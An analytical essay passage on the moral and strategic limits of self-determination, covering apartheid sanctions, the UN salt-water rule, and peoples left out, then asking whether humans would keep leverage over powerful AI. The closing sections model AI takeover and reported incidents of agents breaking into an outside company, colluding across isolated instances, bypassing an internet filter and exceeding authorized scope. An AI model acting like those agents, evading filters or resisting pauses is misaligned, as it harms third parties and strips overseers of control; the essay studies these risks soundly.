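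The Overseas Development Institute's *Sanctions and the South African Economy* (1986) stated that no other country had ever declared itself in favour of apartheid. For decades, this disapproval did little to change how the main Western powers dealt with South Africa. They bought its minerals and valued it as an anti-communist state on the sea route around Africa. In 1977 the Security Council imposed a mandatory arms embargo, but Klotz points out that it cited South Africa's aggression toward its neighbours as the grounds, and that the Western members rejected mandatory economic sanctions.

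American policy changed in 1986, when Congress passed the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act over President Reagan's veto. Reagan opposed sanctions and had introduced limited measures to head off stronger ones. The act banned new American investment and bank loans, as well as sales to the South African police and military, according to the peacebuilding organization Conciliation Resources.

### Klotz on interests

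Like other constructivists, Klotz argues that norms help shape what a state takes its interests to be, as well as making some ways of pursuing them harder. In 1986 the Cold War had not ended, and South Africa's minerals and hostility to communism were still useful to Washington. She therefore attributes the sanctions to a stronger global norm of racial equality, which activists had connected to the American civil rights struggle. Once they had made that connection, many in Congress saw supporting South Africa as a betrayal of what the United States stood for.

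There is some evidence that members of Congress opposed apartheid out of conviction and not just to win votes. Klotz cites a study of voting records and opinion surveys that found no evidence that representatives were directly following their constituents' views on South Africa. She also cites conservative Republicans who turned against apartheid although they had supported Reagan on most other issues. However, a party may also want to avoid looking racist to voters in general.

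Her case has limits, and she acknowledges some of them in her notes. The anti-apartheid movement failed to win comparable sanctions in Britain, where the norm was equally well known. The American act exempted strategic minerals, diamonds and gold (South Africa's largest export), so Congress spared the trade the United States could least easily replace. Reagan's policy of cooperating with Pretoria had also produced poor results by its own standards. South Africa had attacked its neighbours despite regional agreements Washington had promoted, and was violently suppressing protest at home. The new edition of *Norms in International Relations* (Klotz, 2025) retains the original account of how activists turned a domestic injustice into a global problem.

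### Why Pretoria gave way

In *Why South Africa's Apartheid Economy Failed* (1997), the economist Anton Lowenberg attributes the end of apartheid to its economic costs. Farms and mines could use large numbers of unskilled workers whom the government kept poor and moved at will. Manufacturers needed skilled workers who stayed in one place, but apartheid schools trained too few of them and the law restricted where black people could live and work. These policies did more damage as manufacturing grew. The government also spent heavily on administration and defence, and its trade policy left the country dependent on foreign capital.

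Lowenberg and William Kaempfer argue in a book that sanctions played only a small part in ending apartheid. The Independent Institute's review of the book describes apartheid as a way of transferring wealth to white workers and farmers from black people and from white owners of mines and industry. White governments gave it up when it became too expensive, and they had caused most of the expense themselves.

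However, the costs were partly a response to apartheid itself. In 1985, as revolt spread through the black townships, Chase Manhattan stopped renewing its South African loans, and other banks followed. Chase cited financial risk, but that risk came from people resisting apartheid. American shareholders, students and city governments were already pressing companies to leave as well, so even a banker with no opinion on race had reason to stop lending.

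F. W. de Klerk, who became president in 1989, later wrote that sanctions had seriously damaged the economy but that white South Africans were willing to bear it because they feared the alternative was rule by an African National Congress (ANC) with Soviet backing. If so, the collapse of communism in eastern Europe in late 1989 made concession less frightening. In February 1990 de Klerk legalized the ANC and announced Nelson Mandela's release. The collapse explains the timing better than the norm against racial hierarchy does, since governments had been condemning apartheid for some forty years.

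Klotz's argument and the economic one partly explain different things. A norm can help explain why Congress punished a useful ally, while the costs of unrest, skill shortages and war can help explain why that ally gave way. Some white South Africans also changed their beliefs. In 1986 the main Dutch Reformed Church, which had once justified apartheid on biblical grounds, decided that forced separation could not be defended on Christian grounds. In March 1992 about 69 per cent of white voters supported continuing the reforms. De Klerk's campaign had warned them of renewed isolation and conflict if they refused, so the result does not measure how many had come to think that apartheid was wrong.

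## Which peoples the new rule left out

India had taken South Africa to the United Nations over racial discrimination in 1946, but by the mid-1950s its own army was fighting the Nagas, a hill people on the Burmese border who said they had never agreed to Indian rule. Burma was fighting the Karens, and Iraq would soon be fighting the Kurds. All three governments condemned colonialism, and the United Nations' definition of a colony would determine whether that condemnation also applied to them.

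### The salt-water rule

Chapter XI of the Charter covered territories whose peoples did not yet fully govern themselves, but it did not specify where those territories had to be. Portugal took advantage of this by calling Angola and Mozambique Portuguese provinces. In 1959 the General Assembly asked a six-member committee to work out which territories the chapter covered. Britain, the Netherlands and the United States represented the colonial powers on the committee, and the other members were India, Mexico and Morocco.

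The Assembly adopted the committee's principles as Resolution 1541 on 15 December 1960, the day after Resolution 1514. Under the UN General Assembly's *Principles which should guide Members in determining whether or not an obligation exists* (1960), a territory is presumed to be a colony if it is "geographically separate and is distinct ethnically and/or culturally" from the country administering it. Members could then consider other evidence, such as whether the law arbitrarily kept the inhabitants in a subordinate position.

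The order of these steps mattered. Suppose a government denies the vote to two peoples, each with its own language. One lives on an island 2,000 kilometres from the capital, and the other lives in a valley 200 kilometres away by road. The islanders pass the first step, and their lack of a vote then strengthens their case. The valley people fail it, so nobody at the United Nations has to consider how their government treats them. The text does not mention the sea, but in practice members applied it to overseas territories, and critics called this the salt-water rule.

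Formally, Resolution 1541 settled only which governments had to send the United Nations information about their territories. But the list of those territories also showed which peoples could invoke Resolution 1514. A territory could leave the list by becoming independent, by freely associating with another state while keeping the right to change that arrangement, or by joining another state on equal terms. Before a territory joined another state, its people had to have free political institutions and choose the union in an impartial vote open to every adult.

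### The Belgian thesis

Belgium had been proposing a much wider definition for years. The Belgian delegate, Fernand van Langenhove, argued in the UN General Assembly's *Third Committee, 446th Meeting* (1952) that self-determination was universal and that members were arbitrarily limiting it to overseas colonies. He said the League of Nations Covenant had promised just treatment to the native inhabitants of all territories its members controlled, but that many Indigenous peoples had lost this protection because their governments denied that Chapter XI applied to them. He also mentioned separatist movements in the new states and countries that had lost their independence since the war. He noted that Stalin favoured secession for colonies but not for regions next to Russia.

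British officials made much the same argument. *Defending Empire at the United Nations* quotes Sir Hilton Poynton's 1947 complaint that people praised a state for expanding over land but condemned it for expanding over water. Sir Alan Burns, who had represented Britain on the Trusteeship Council, called this the "Salt Water Fallacy".

Belgium's motives were self-interested. *Defending Empire at the United Nations* links the thesis to Belgium's wish to shield abuses in its African colonies from criticism. In the same speech, van Langenhove said that some peoples in Africa and New Guinea could not yet govern themselves, and he objected to plebiscites whenever a colony asked for one. His proposal could therefore have put many more peoples under international scrutiny without making any of them independent.

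But the argument was good, whatever Belgium's reasons for making it. If foreign rule wrongs a people, it is hard to see why the wrong should depend on whether the conquerors came by land or by sea.

Old and new states had similar reasons to reject a duty to report on peoples within their borders. The United States would have had to report on Native Americans, the Soviet Union on Central Asia and the Baltic countries, and India on the Nagas. Latin American governments argued that their Indigenous inhabitants were already citizens of independent republics. This distinguished them from most colonized peoples, though literacy requirements kept many Indigenous people from voting in Peru, Ecuador and Brazil until around 1980 or later.

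Some opponents of empire were willing to let existing borders change. Jamil Baroody of Saudi Arabia answered van Langenhove that afternoon, saying that minorities should be free to secede when their interests required it. He thought few would want to if their governments treated them well, and pointed out that Ireland had seceded and still lived peacefully beside Britain. In 1960, when the Assembly had many more new states, Resolution 1514 included a clause on territorial integrity. It also left "peoples" undefined, which Basu Mellish says later caused problems for some post-colonial governments when their own minorities sought separation.

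### The Nagas and their advocates

The Nagas had much the same moral claim against India as Indians had had against Britain. The British had conquered their hills and governed them separately from the plains. Naga leaders declared independence on 14 August 1947, a day before India became independent. They organized a plebiscite in 1951 and said that 99 per cent of voters had supported independence. The plebiscite was not impartial, and the many Naga communities did not all want the same thing, but India never offered them a fairer vote.

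The Nagas could make the hills expensive to police but could not threaten the Indian state. Both superpowers wanted India's goodwill, and Burma, which also had Naga inhabitants, would have lost territory to an independent Nagaland. No government stood to gain enough from the claim to take it up at the United Nations.

In *Nation-Making*, the historian Lydia Walker (2024) uses the term "states-in-waiting" for territories that claimed statehood but had not received independence. Their leaders had no seat at the United Nations, so they had to work through unofficial channels. Walker's *Advocates of Not-Quite Independence* describes the Naga leader Angami Zapu Phizo's journey to London in 1960 to look for help. He got it from Michael Scott, an Anglican priest who had been petitioning the United Nations for years on behalf of the Herero people of South West Africa.

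In *States-in-Waiting*, Walker argues that such advocates had their own agendas and loyalties, which could undermine the people they were supposed to help. Scott joined a peace mission to Nagaland in 1964 with Jayaprakash Narayan. The mission helped arrange a ceasefire, then proposed that the Nagas choose of their own free will to join India. Narayan, a veteran of India's independence struggle, did not think of Indian rule as colonial. India expelled Scott in 1966, and Phizo remained in London until he died in 1990. A ceasefire agreed in 1997 did not settle the claim either.

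Scott pleaded for both the Herero and the Nagas, so the two cases can be roughly compared. South West Africa had been a League mandate, and most United Nations members were willing to confront South Africa over it, but few wanted to confront India over the Nagas. According to a post on the Past & Present website, claimants had to prove they deserved statehood, as if recognition were a moral question rather than a strategic one. If the strength of their case had decided the matter, the Nagas should at least have received a hearing.

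### Biafra and Bangladesh

The Biafrans had much more power than the Nagas. Eastern Nigeria declared independence as Biafra in May 1967, the year after mobs and soldiers killed thousands of easterners in the north, most of them Igbo. Biafra had about 14 million people, an army and much of Nigeria's oil. But at least a third of its inhabitants were not Igbo, and many of them did not want to live in an Igbo-led state.

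According to Methfessel (2025), in *Territorial Conflicts on the World Stage*, Biafra was the first to justify a claim to independence by pointing to grave human rights violations. Nigeria's blockade caused mass starvation, and estimates of the dead range from about half a million to three million. Yet only Tanzania, Gabon, Ivory Coast, Zambia and Haiti recognized Biafra. France secretly armed it, partly to weaken Nigeria and British influence in Africa, while Britain and the Soviet Union supplied the Nigerian government.

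Most African governments feared that a Biafran victory would unsettle the borders they had pledged in 1964 to respect. Belgium had recently supported the secession of Katanga, a mineral-rich province of the Congo, within days of the Congo's independence, so these governments could plausibly see secession as a way for Europeans to keep control. They insisted on handling the Biafran conflict within Africa, and it never reached the United Nations agenda. Methfessel found that, of the four African states that had recognized Biafra, only Zambia mentioned doing so in the General Assembly's 1968 general debate. Biafra surrendered in January 1970.

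The Bengalis of East Pakistan had an unusually strong claim to independence. They were a majority of Pakistan's population, and about 1,600 kilometres of Indian territory separated them from the government in West Pakistan. In March 1971, after their main party had won a national election, Pakistan's army began killing civilians. But when India invaded in support of Bangladesh's independence, the General Assembly voted 104 to 11 for a ceasefire and withdrawal. Bangladesh won independence militarily when the Pakistani forces surrendered nine days later, and it joined the United Nations in 1974.

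### West Papua's "act of free choice"

The salt-water rule should have protected West Papua, the western half of New Guinea. The Netherlands had kept the territory when Indonesia became independent, and the Papuans were ethnically distinct from both the Dutch and most Indonesians. Indonesia said West Papua belonged to it because both had been part of the Dutch East Indies, and called the Dutch plan for a supervised plebiscite "another Katanga".

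The Papuans had little leverage and depended on Dutch support. The Netherlands depended on the United States, which changed sides when Indonesia threatened war. President Kennedy wanted the goodwill of non-aligned countries and feared that the Soviet Union would benefit from a war. In a treaty of August 1962, Indonesia promised to hold an act of self-determination by the end of 1969 in which all adults could take part. It took over the territory in 1963.

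Indonesia selected about a thousand Papuans to decide, for a population of roughly 800,000, whether to remain with Indonesia. Methfessel reports that officials still had to intimidate them to get the result they wanted, and that informed outsiders expected a free vote to favour independence. Even so, the secretary-general's representative concluded, with some reservations, that the people had expressed a wish to stay.

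The 1969 vote on West Papua's integration into Indonesia met none of the conditions that the General Assembly had set for integration nine years earlier. Ghana's ambassador called it a "mockery of the democratic process", and Sierra Leone's warned that white governments in southern Africa could copy it. Papuan campaigners had told African governments that they were a Black people struggling against foreign rulers, and some seem to have listened. But the Assembly took note of the result by 84 votes to none, with 30 abstentions. Indonesia was a large, influential member that would have lost land and valuable copper and gold if West Papua had become independent, and most governments had little to gain by offending it.

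### Western Sahara

The Sahrawis of Western Sahara, a former Spanish colony, have a particularly strong legal claim. The New York City Bar Association's *The Legal Issues Involved In The Western Sahara Dispute* (2012) treats self-determination as their right under international law. The Assembly had called for a referendum there, and in October 1975 the International Court of Justice found no ties to Morocco that would override the inhabitants' self-determination. Morocco nevertheless sent hundreds of thousands of civilians across the border that November, and Spain agreed to hand the territory to Morocco and Mauritania. The United States supported Morocco, a reliable Cold War ally.

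The Polisario Front, a Sahrawi movement backed by Algeria, fought a guerrilla war and gained much more African support than Biafra had. By July 1980 more than half the members of the Organization of African Unity had recognized the state Polisario proclaimed. That state took its seat in the organization in 1984, and Morocco left in protest. African governments could support the Sahrawis without endangering their own frontiers, because an independent Western Sahara would keep its colonial border, while an independent Biafra would have changed Nigeria's.

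Indonesia's annexation of East Timor, a former Portuguese colony, shows how a people's claim can survive while they lack the power to enforce it. In December 1976 the Assembly condemned the annexation by 68 votes to 20, with 49 abstentions, and East Timor stayed on the United Nations list. In 1999, after an economic crisis brought down President Suharto, Indonesia allowed a referendum. East Timor became independent in 2002. West Papua was no longer on the list, so its campaigners had no comparable legal status to invoke when Suharto fell.

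Morocco's hold on Western Sahara has become more secure. The 1991 ceasefire was supposed to lead to a referendum, but Morocco and the Polisario Front, the Sahrawi independence movement, could not agree on who should vote. The United States recognized Moroccan sovereignty in December 2020, and France and Britain later endorsed Morocco's plan for autonomy under its rule. On 31 October 2025, the Security Council made that plan the basis for negotiations, by 11 votes to none. Russia, China and Pakistan abstained, and Algeria did not take part. The resolution referred to self-determination and extended the United Nations mission to the end of October 2026, but it described autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty as potentially the most feasible outcome. The Sahrawis still have a legal right to choose, but they are under strong pressure to accept Morocco's plan.

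### New Caledonia and the rest of the list

Of the seventeen territories on the current United Nations list, all but Western Sahara and Gibraltar are islands or island groups. Britain administers ten, the United States three, France two and New Zealand one. Western Sahara has had no recognized administering power since Spain withdrew. The list includes no territory that members regard as an ordinary part of an independent state, even if its people strongly want to leave.

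New Caledonia, which France annexed in 1853, returned to the list in 1986 at the urging of its Pacific neighbours. Its Indigenous people, the Kanaks, are now only about two-fifths of the population, partly because of French policy. In 1972 Prime Minister Pierre Messmer recommended mass immigration to keep Kanak nationalism from threatening French control. The salt-water rule identifies New Caledonia as a colony, but it does not specify whether people who arrived under colonial control should help decide when that control ends.

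France and the Kanak parties compromised by limiting the independence vote to people with long-standing ties to the territory. Independence lost with 43 per cent in 2018 and 47 per cent in 2020, and most Kanaks boycotted a third referendum in 2021. In July 2025, after the previous year's violence over voting rights, negotiators signed an agreement at Bougival, near Paris, to create a "State of New Caledonia" within the French constitution. The main independence coalition, the FLNKS, rejected it that August. The government and the remaining parties signed a supplementary agreement in January 2026. Kanaks have won more from France than most Indigenous peoples have won from their governments, but they cannot win an independence vote without persuading some of the settlers and their descendants.

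### Indigenous peoples in settler states

*International Law and the Diversity of Indigenous Peoples* (Fodella, 2012) describes Indigenous peoples as distinct societies descended from those who lived in a land when settlers occupied or conquered it. By this description, many have the same moral complaint as colonized peoples overseas. In their case, though, the settlers stayed, became the majority in countries such as Australia, Canada and the United States, and gained independence for themselves.

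Some Indigenous peoples also had treaties. In 1923 Deskaheh, a Cayuga chief, went to the League of Nations for the Six Nations of the Grand River, who said they had dealt with the British Crown as allies and had never become Canada's subjects. A few governments offered to raise the case, but Britain persuaded them to drop it. The Six Nations could embarrass Canada but could not impose serious consequences on it for ignoring them.

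The UN General Assembly adopted the *United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples* 84 years later, in September 2007. It affirms that Indigenous peoples have a right to self-determination, including autonomy in their internal affairs. The Assembly had postponed its decision the previous December after African governments, led by Namibia, raised concerns about secession and about which of their peoples would count as Indigenous. Namibia owed its independence to a long international campaign for self-determination. The final text protects the territorial integrity of existing states.

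The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples passed in 2007 by 144 votes to 4, with Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States opposed. All four reversed their positions by the end of 2010. This probably reflects some moral change, since Indigenous voters were too few to force it in most of these countries. The reversal also committed them to fairly little, because the declaration is not binding and authorizes nobody to secede. Where governments have conceded land or a share of power, Indigenous people have often had a court ruling or a treaty to rely on. Without either, they depend heavily on the majority's goodwill. In October 2023, about 60 per cent of Australian voters rejected a constitutional advisory body for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander peoples.

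### Whether a wider rule would have meant more war

The best defence of the salt-water rule is that almost any other rule would have put most of the new borders in question. Nearly every African colony contained many peoples, and a border drawn around one of them would usually have created a new minority. Biafra's own minorities could have made the same argument for leaving Biafra. Methfessel finds that secessions and annexations rarely succeeded during the Cold War, and credits African and Asian governments with much of this stability. When Somalia invaded Ethiopia in 1977 to annex a region where many Somalis lived, even pro-Western African states accepted Soviet and Cuban help for Ethiopia because it preserved the existing border.

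But fixed borders did not bring peace to the people inside them. Nigeria, Pakistan, Burma and India all fought long or very deadly wars to keep territory. The International Peace Institute's *Competing Claims* reported that at least half the wars of its day involved groups who said that the states they wanted to leave had violated their right to self-determination. We cannot tell from this figure whether a wider right would have caused even more fighting or whether refusing claims caused the fighting already under way.

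The Assembly could also have considered independence for peoples whose government was killing them in large numbers, which was one option between refusing all secessions and accepting any that a group demanded. This would have helped the Biafrans and Bengalis while leaving most borders alone, and it might have made governments more careful. But it would also have given rebels a reason to provoke a massacre, and a government that expected to lose a province might have fought harder at the start. The existing rule let a government keep its territory however it treated the inhabitants. There are too few comparable cases to say with confidence which rule would have led to more deaths.

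The defence also cannot justify what happened in West Papua and Western Sahara. Both already had colonial borders, so a free vote there would have applied the rule without extending it.

### What the exclusions imply about moral change and leverage

| Claimants | Did they claim a whole colony? | Main sources of leverage | Members with most to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagas | No | Guerrilla war | India and Burma |
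| Biafrans | No | An army, oil and French arms | Nigeria and other African states with many peoples |
| West Papuans | Yes, after Indonesia left the Dutch empire | Dutch support until 1962 | Indonesia |
| Sahrawis | Yes | Guerrilla war with Algerian support | Morocco |
| Indigenous peoples in settler states | Usually not | Treaties, courts and publicity | Australia, Canada, the United States and others |

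As a moral explanation, the belief that Europeans should not rule other races overseas fits the record better than the broader belief that every people may choose its own rulers. If governments had come to hold the broader belief, the strength of a people's claim should have mattered more than the kind of border around it, and the cases are strong evidence that it did not. The narrower belief explains why many sincere opponents of colonialism did not see the Nagas as a colonized people. But it was also convenient for the new states, because it required sacrifices only from Europeans.

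Leverage over one's own ruler does not explain the pattern either. Biafra was far stronger than Nauru, yet Nauru became a state while Nigeria was starving Biafra into surrender. Other governments could support Nauru with votes and legal arguments at no risk to themselves, but Biafra's claim threatened many of them. An explanation based on leverage therefore has to include the interests of other governments, as well as what the claimants could do to their ruler.

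Tanzania and Zambia both contained many peoples and had reason to fear the precedent of Biafra's secession, but they recognized Biafra anyway. Tanzania hoped to force Nigeria to negotiate, and Zambia was appalled by the suffering. Zambia's foreign minister told the General Assembly that indiscriminate slaughter could not create real unity. Their recognition did not save Biafra, but it is some of the best evidence in these cases of governments acting on moral conviction against their own interests.

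## Whether humans would have leverage over powerful AI systems

Most colonized peoples could withhold something their rulers wanted, or had supporters who could. Some writers on AI have asked whether humans would have similar leverage if AI systems became more capable than people. The answer depends partly on who would hold power. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect people to lose influence over governments and companies that use AI, even if no AI system seeks power. Two other works consider AI systems that pursue their own goals. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) asks when such a system would trade with humans and when it would rob them. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) ask whether giving AI systems legal rights would keep peace between them and humans.

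These authors mostly write about workers, citizens and companies, so the parallels with colonies in the table are inference.

| Source of leverage | Colonial example | Possible human equivalent | Do writers on AI discuss the equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour and taxes | Indian noncooperation | Work and taxes that institutions still need | Yes |
| Revolt | Algeria's war | Protest, sabotage or uprising | Yes, for citizens against a state |
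| Cost of a garrison | France's 400,000 troops in Algeria | The cost of policing people | Partly; the link to colonial garrisons is inference |
| Rival patrons | Egypt in the 1950s | AI systems competing for people's work | Yes |
| Votes | The General Assembly majority | Elections and control of the law | Yes, for national elections |

### If institutions no longer needed people

People influence governments and companies deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people have at least as much influence without trying, because institutions cannot run without their work. Workers have received about 60 per cent of American national income for over a century. States have depended on citizens for taxes, administration and soldiers, which helps explain why many states built schools and gave more people the vote.

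If AI did most of this work more cheaply, a company could ignore a strike and a government could tax AI profits instead of wages. Nobody would have to plan this, because firms that kept expensive human staff would lose business to firms that did not, and governments would fear falling behind their rivals. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to a rentier state, which lives on oil or similar income and can keep the army and the elite loyal without asking much of its citizens. The government could share its AI revenue, but people would then depend on it more than it depended on them.

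Noncooperation in India would have achieved much less against a government with AI clerks and tax collectors, because resignations would hardly have disrupted its work.

Human soldiers can also refuse orders, as French conscripts did during the generals' revolt in Algiers, or overthrow their own government, as Portuguese officers did. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken this restraint on governments, because automated forces could replace people who might refuse, and better surveillance could let a government stop protests before they grew. Elections might continue, but politicians would increasingly rely on AI systems to draft and carry out laws.

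They make one comparison with colonized peoples. Many Indigenous artists in North America have better tools and wider audiences than before, yet their cultures remain marginal within the states around them. Human culture could flourish in a similar way while people lost control over society's direction. In a worse outcome, AI systems would outbid people for land and energy until many could not afford necessities.

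Rulers' need for people may explain less than Kulveit and colleagues suggest. Retired people do little paid work but do well in many democracies because they vote. Norway stayed democratic after it found oil, though it was already a stable democracy and still taxed its people's wages. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that scenarios of gradual disempowerment also assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Governments could interrupt it, but each would worry that the others might carry on.

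### Cheap occupation

Gartzke and Rohner's theory implies that conquest could become profitable again if a few people could control many. AI could make that possible because patrol robots, unlike the conscripts France sent to Algeria, would not have to leave other jobs. But occupation would still use chips and electricity that could have had other uses.

Leverage also depends on what the occupier wants. British rule in India relied on Indian labour and taxes, which Indians could withhold. The settlers who took most of Australia and North America mainly wanted land, which the inhabitants could keep only by fighting. People would be in something like the Indians' position if AI systems wanted human work, but closer to that of Aboriginal Australians if the systems wanted the land, minerals and electricity that people use. This comparison is inference, but the more optimistic models depend on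 the same distinction.

### Trading or stealing

Thompson imagines a superintelligent system that needs zinc to make paperclips and gives human welfare no weight. Humans own the zinc. He considers four situations, each worse for humans than the one before:

- Humans can punish theft, for example by capping the system's electricity or computing power. They will do so if punishment costs them less than the theft, and the system will therefore trade.
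- Humans cannot punish the system but can move their production to a rival that takes less. A patient system then takes only part of what they produce, so that they stay.
- Humans cannot leave, because there is only one dominant system or because the rivals collude. A patient system then taxes them and leaves enough to keep them producing.
- The system has only one chance to take anything. Humans produce just enough to live on, and a fairly patient system pays them in advance to produce more.

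On this account, the worst outcome requires a system that humans cannot punish or escape and that cares little about the future.

An example with invented numbers shows how the third case works. Suppose seizing everything would bring the system 100 units this year and 10 units in each later year, because people who had lost everything would produce very little. A tax would bring 30 units every year. If the system values a unit next year at 0.9 units today, the tax is worth 300 units in total (30 ÷ 0.1) and the seizure 190 (100 now and 90 for all later years), so the system would tax. If it values a unit next year at only 0.5 units today, the tax is worth 60 and the seizure 110, so it would seize everything.

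Now suppose that the system could run the seized mines with robots. Its income after a seizure would be higher, and it would have to be more patient to prefer the tax:

| Yearly income after a seizure | Lowest value of a unit next year at which taxing pays |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 0.88 |
| 25 | 0.93 |
| 30 | None |

Once the robots produce as much as the tax would bring in, an AI system's patience no longer protects people, however patient it is. Thompson assumes that human output will stay valuable enough to prevent this, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that it will. A patient system would also have good reason to spend years building robots until it no longer needed people, which Thompson's model does not allow for.

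Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because people can back it up and it has no natural lifespan. That is plausible for a system that is already secure, but one that expected its developer to replace it next year might be in a hurry.

Thompson takes the idea of payment in advance from Peter Leeson's work on west central Africa shortly before colonial rule. Producers there feared armed middlemen, so they kept few goods in store and took payment for goods they would deliver later, which gave the middlemen a reason to come back and trade. But a strong enough ruler can force people to produce. In the Congo Free State, Leopold's agents took hostages to make villagers collect rubber. Thompson accepts that a superintelligence might enslave people, and argues that a patient owner would keep them healthy and productive. Even if he is right, the enslaved people would have no standing,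 because they would still be property.

### Legal rights for AI systems

Salib and Goldstein consider AI systems that are strong enough to threaten humanity but could still lose a fight. In their model, humans attack by shutting down, retraining or completely controlling the AIs, and the AIs attack by disempowering humans for good. The numbers are illustrative payoffs:

| | AIs leave humans alone | AIs attack |
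|---|---|---|
| Humans leave AIs alone | 3,000 each | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 |
| Humans attack | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 | 1,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000, although both could have had 3,000.

A promise not to delete AI systems might not solve this. Suppose humans could gain 3,000 by leaving the AIs alone and 5,000 by exploiting them if they did not resist. Humans could give up 1,500 of the 5,000, enough to make the AIs prefer obedience to war, and still do better than 3,000. But if exploitation yielded only 3,999, a large enough concession would leave humans with less than 3,000, so they would have no reason to offer it. The AIs would also expect humans to break a promise they would gain by breaking. Peoples governed under mandates had similar reasons to distrust the "sacred trust".

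Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI could then design a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could enforce the agreement. If each trade brings each side 3 units, 1,667 trades bring each side 5,001, slightly more than a successful attack would. Both sides then have a reason to keep trading, but only if each expects the other to do the same, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking.

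They leave out discounting and say that including it would generally require more trades. In their example, however, if discounting is too steep, no number of trades is enough. If each trade is worth 0.06 per cent less to the parties than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 5,000 (3 ÷ 0.0006). With one trade a day, each side would therefore have to value next year's gains at more than about 80 per cent of this year's. Larger or more frequent trades would make this condition easier to meet, and their paper predicts many billions of trades.

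The AIs must also keep wanting what humans sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that this could continue even if AIs were better at everything. A tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she saves money by paying an accountant $300 and using that time to earn $500. Similarly, an AI short of chips might hire people to maintain its servers and save its computing power for more valuable work. But the lawyer would also hire the accountant for $30, so the argument gives a reason to expect trade without guaranteeing a wage that people can live on.

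They acknowledge that the argument fails if the scarce resource is energy, which humans also need, because the AI would then do best to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". It also fails if the AI is so powerful that it could win with almost no losses or effort, or if it has nothing better to do with its own time and resources than the work people could do.

Trade often goes with peace but does not guarantee it. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding less religious violence in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had long traded with each other. But the English East India Company had traded in Bengal for about a century before it took power there after 1757. Contracts also need a court that both sides obey, and Europeans in nineteenth-century China used their strength to avoid Chinese courts. An AI system stronger than the government might also avoid that government's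 courts.

Other proposals differ on how much control humans should keep. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that the law could give AIs rights and still let humans turn them off after a fair procedure. *Against Coercion* (2026) would instead give an AI permanent ownership of its weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine its behaviour) and the computers it needs to exist. That might make the AI feel safer, but humans would give up one of their main ways of stopping it.

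### What humans controlled in 2026

As of October 2026, humans were still the stronger party. Companies owned AI systems as property, and humans owned all the computers. The largest AI data centre in operation had a capacity of about 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, and people could cut off its electricity.

OpenAI and Anthropic both used this control that year. In July, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, which had disclosed break-ins by its own models, said in *Improving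 our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused riskier training environments for several weeks.

On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and announced a wider pause for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI also shelved the October release of a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

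These pauses are good evidence that companies could still stop training their systems, but they do not show whether a more capable system could prevent a pause. Humans also have to notice misconduct before they can punish it. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI took about a week to find that its own agents had probably carried it out.

A few executives made these decisions, so most people had this leverage only through governments, or as customers and employees. Executives also have reasons not to use it. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, and Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In Thompson's terms, a threat to stop a system is credible only if the losses from stopping it are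 smaller than the harm it does.

Companies may lose more by switching off their AI systems as they rely more on them, for example if the systems come to do most of their research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its Claude models led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures.

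Nobody can say with confidence how long humans will control AI systems, but they could use that control now to secure terms that would apply after it ends. Colonial powers tried this. Britain kept airfields in Iraq and France kept oil concessions in Algeria, but only until Iraq and Algeria were able to reject these terms.

### Whether rival AI systems would compete for human support

If several AI systems became powerful, people might be able to play them off against one another, as Egypt did with the superpowers. Thompson's second case rests on this idea. *Against Coercion* also predicts many distinct systems in different countries, and argues that these systems would value a shared legal order partly as protection from one another.

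Competition between AI systems would help people only if they had something to offer. As long as human institutions decide who may build a power station or own land, AI systems would have reason to seek the support of voters and officials. People could also offer their work, if it was still valuable, but they would need to be free to take it elsewhere. Between the world wars, many West Africans moved from French territory to the British Gold Coast, partly to escape forced labour. French officials worried about losing workers, yet France did not abolish forced labour in its colonies until 1946.

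The systems might also cooperate with one another. Salib and Goldstein treat AIs as a single player partly because copies with the same goals could coordinate. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported some evidence of coordination in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files before and during the Hugging Face attack, and about 700 of them joined it. These agents all came from one company, so this is weaker evidence about whether systems from different companies would collude.

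Even real rivals may decide that protecting a weaker people is not worth a conflict. In the 1880s Samori Touré, who ruled a large state in West Africa, sought British protection against the French. Britain did not want a confrontation with France and turned him down. French forces captured him in 1898.

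## Whether AI systems would keep counting humans

Unlike Samori Touré, who asked for protection as an outsider, humans would face powerful AI systems from inside the existing legal system. Humans already own property, vote, bring lawsuits and write the laws that apply to AI systems, which have no standing. If AI systems became the stronger party, humans would need to keep the standing they already have, whereas colonized peoples had to win theirs.

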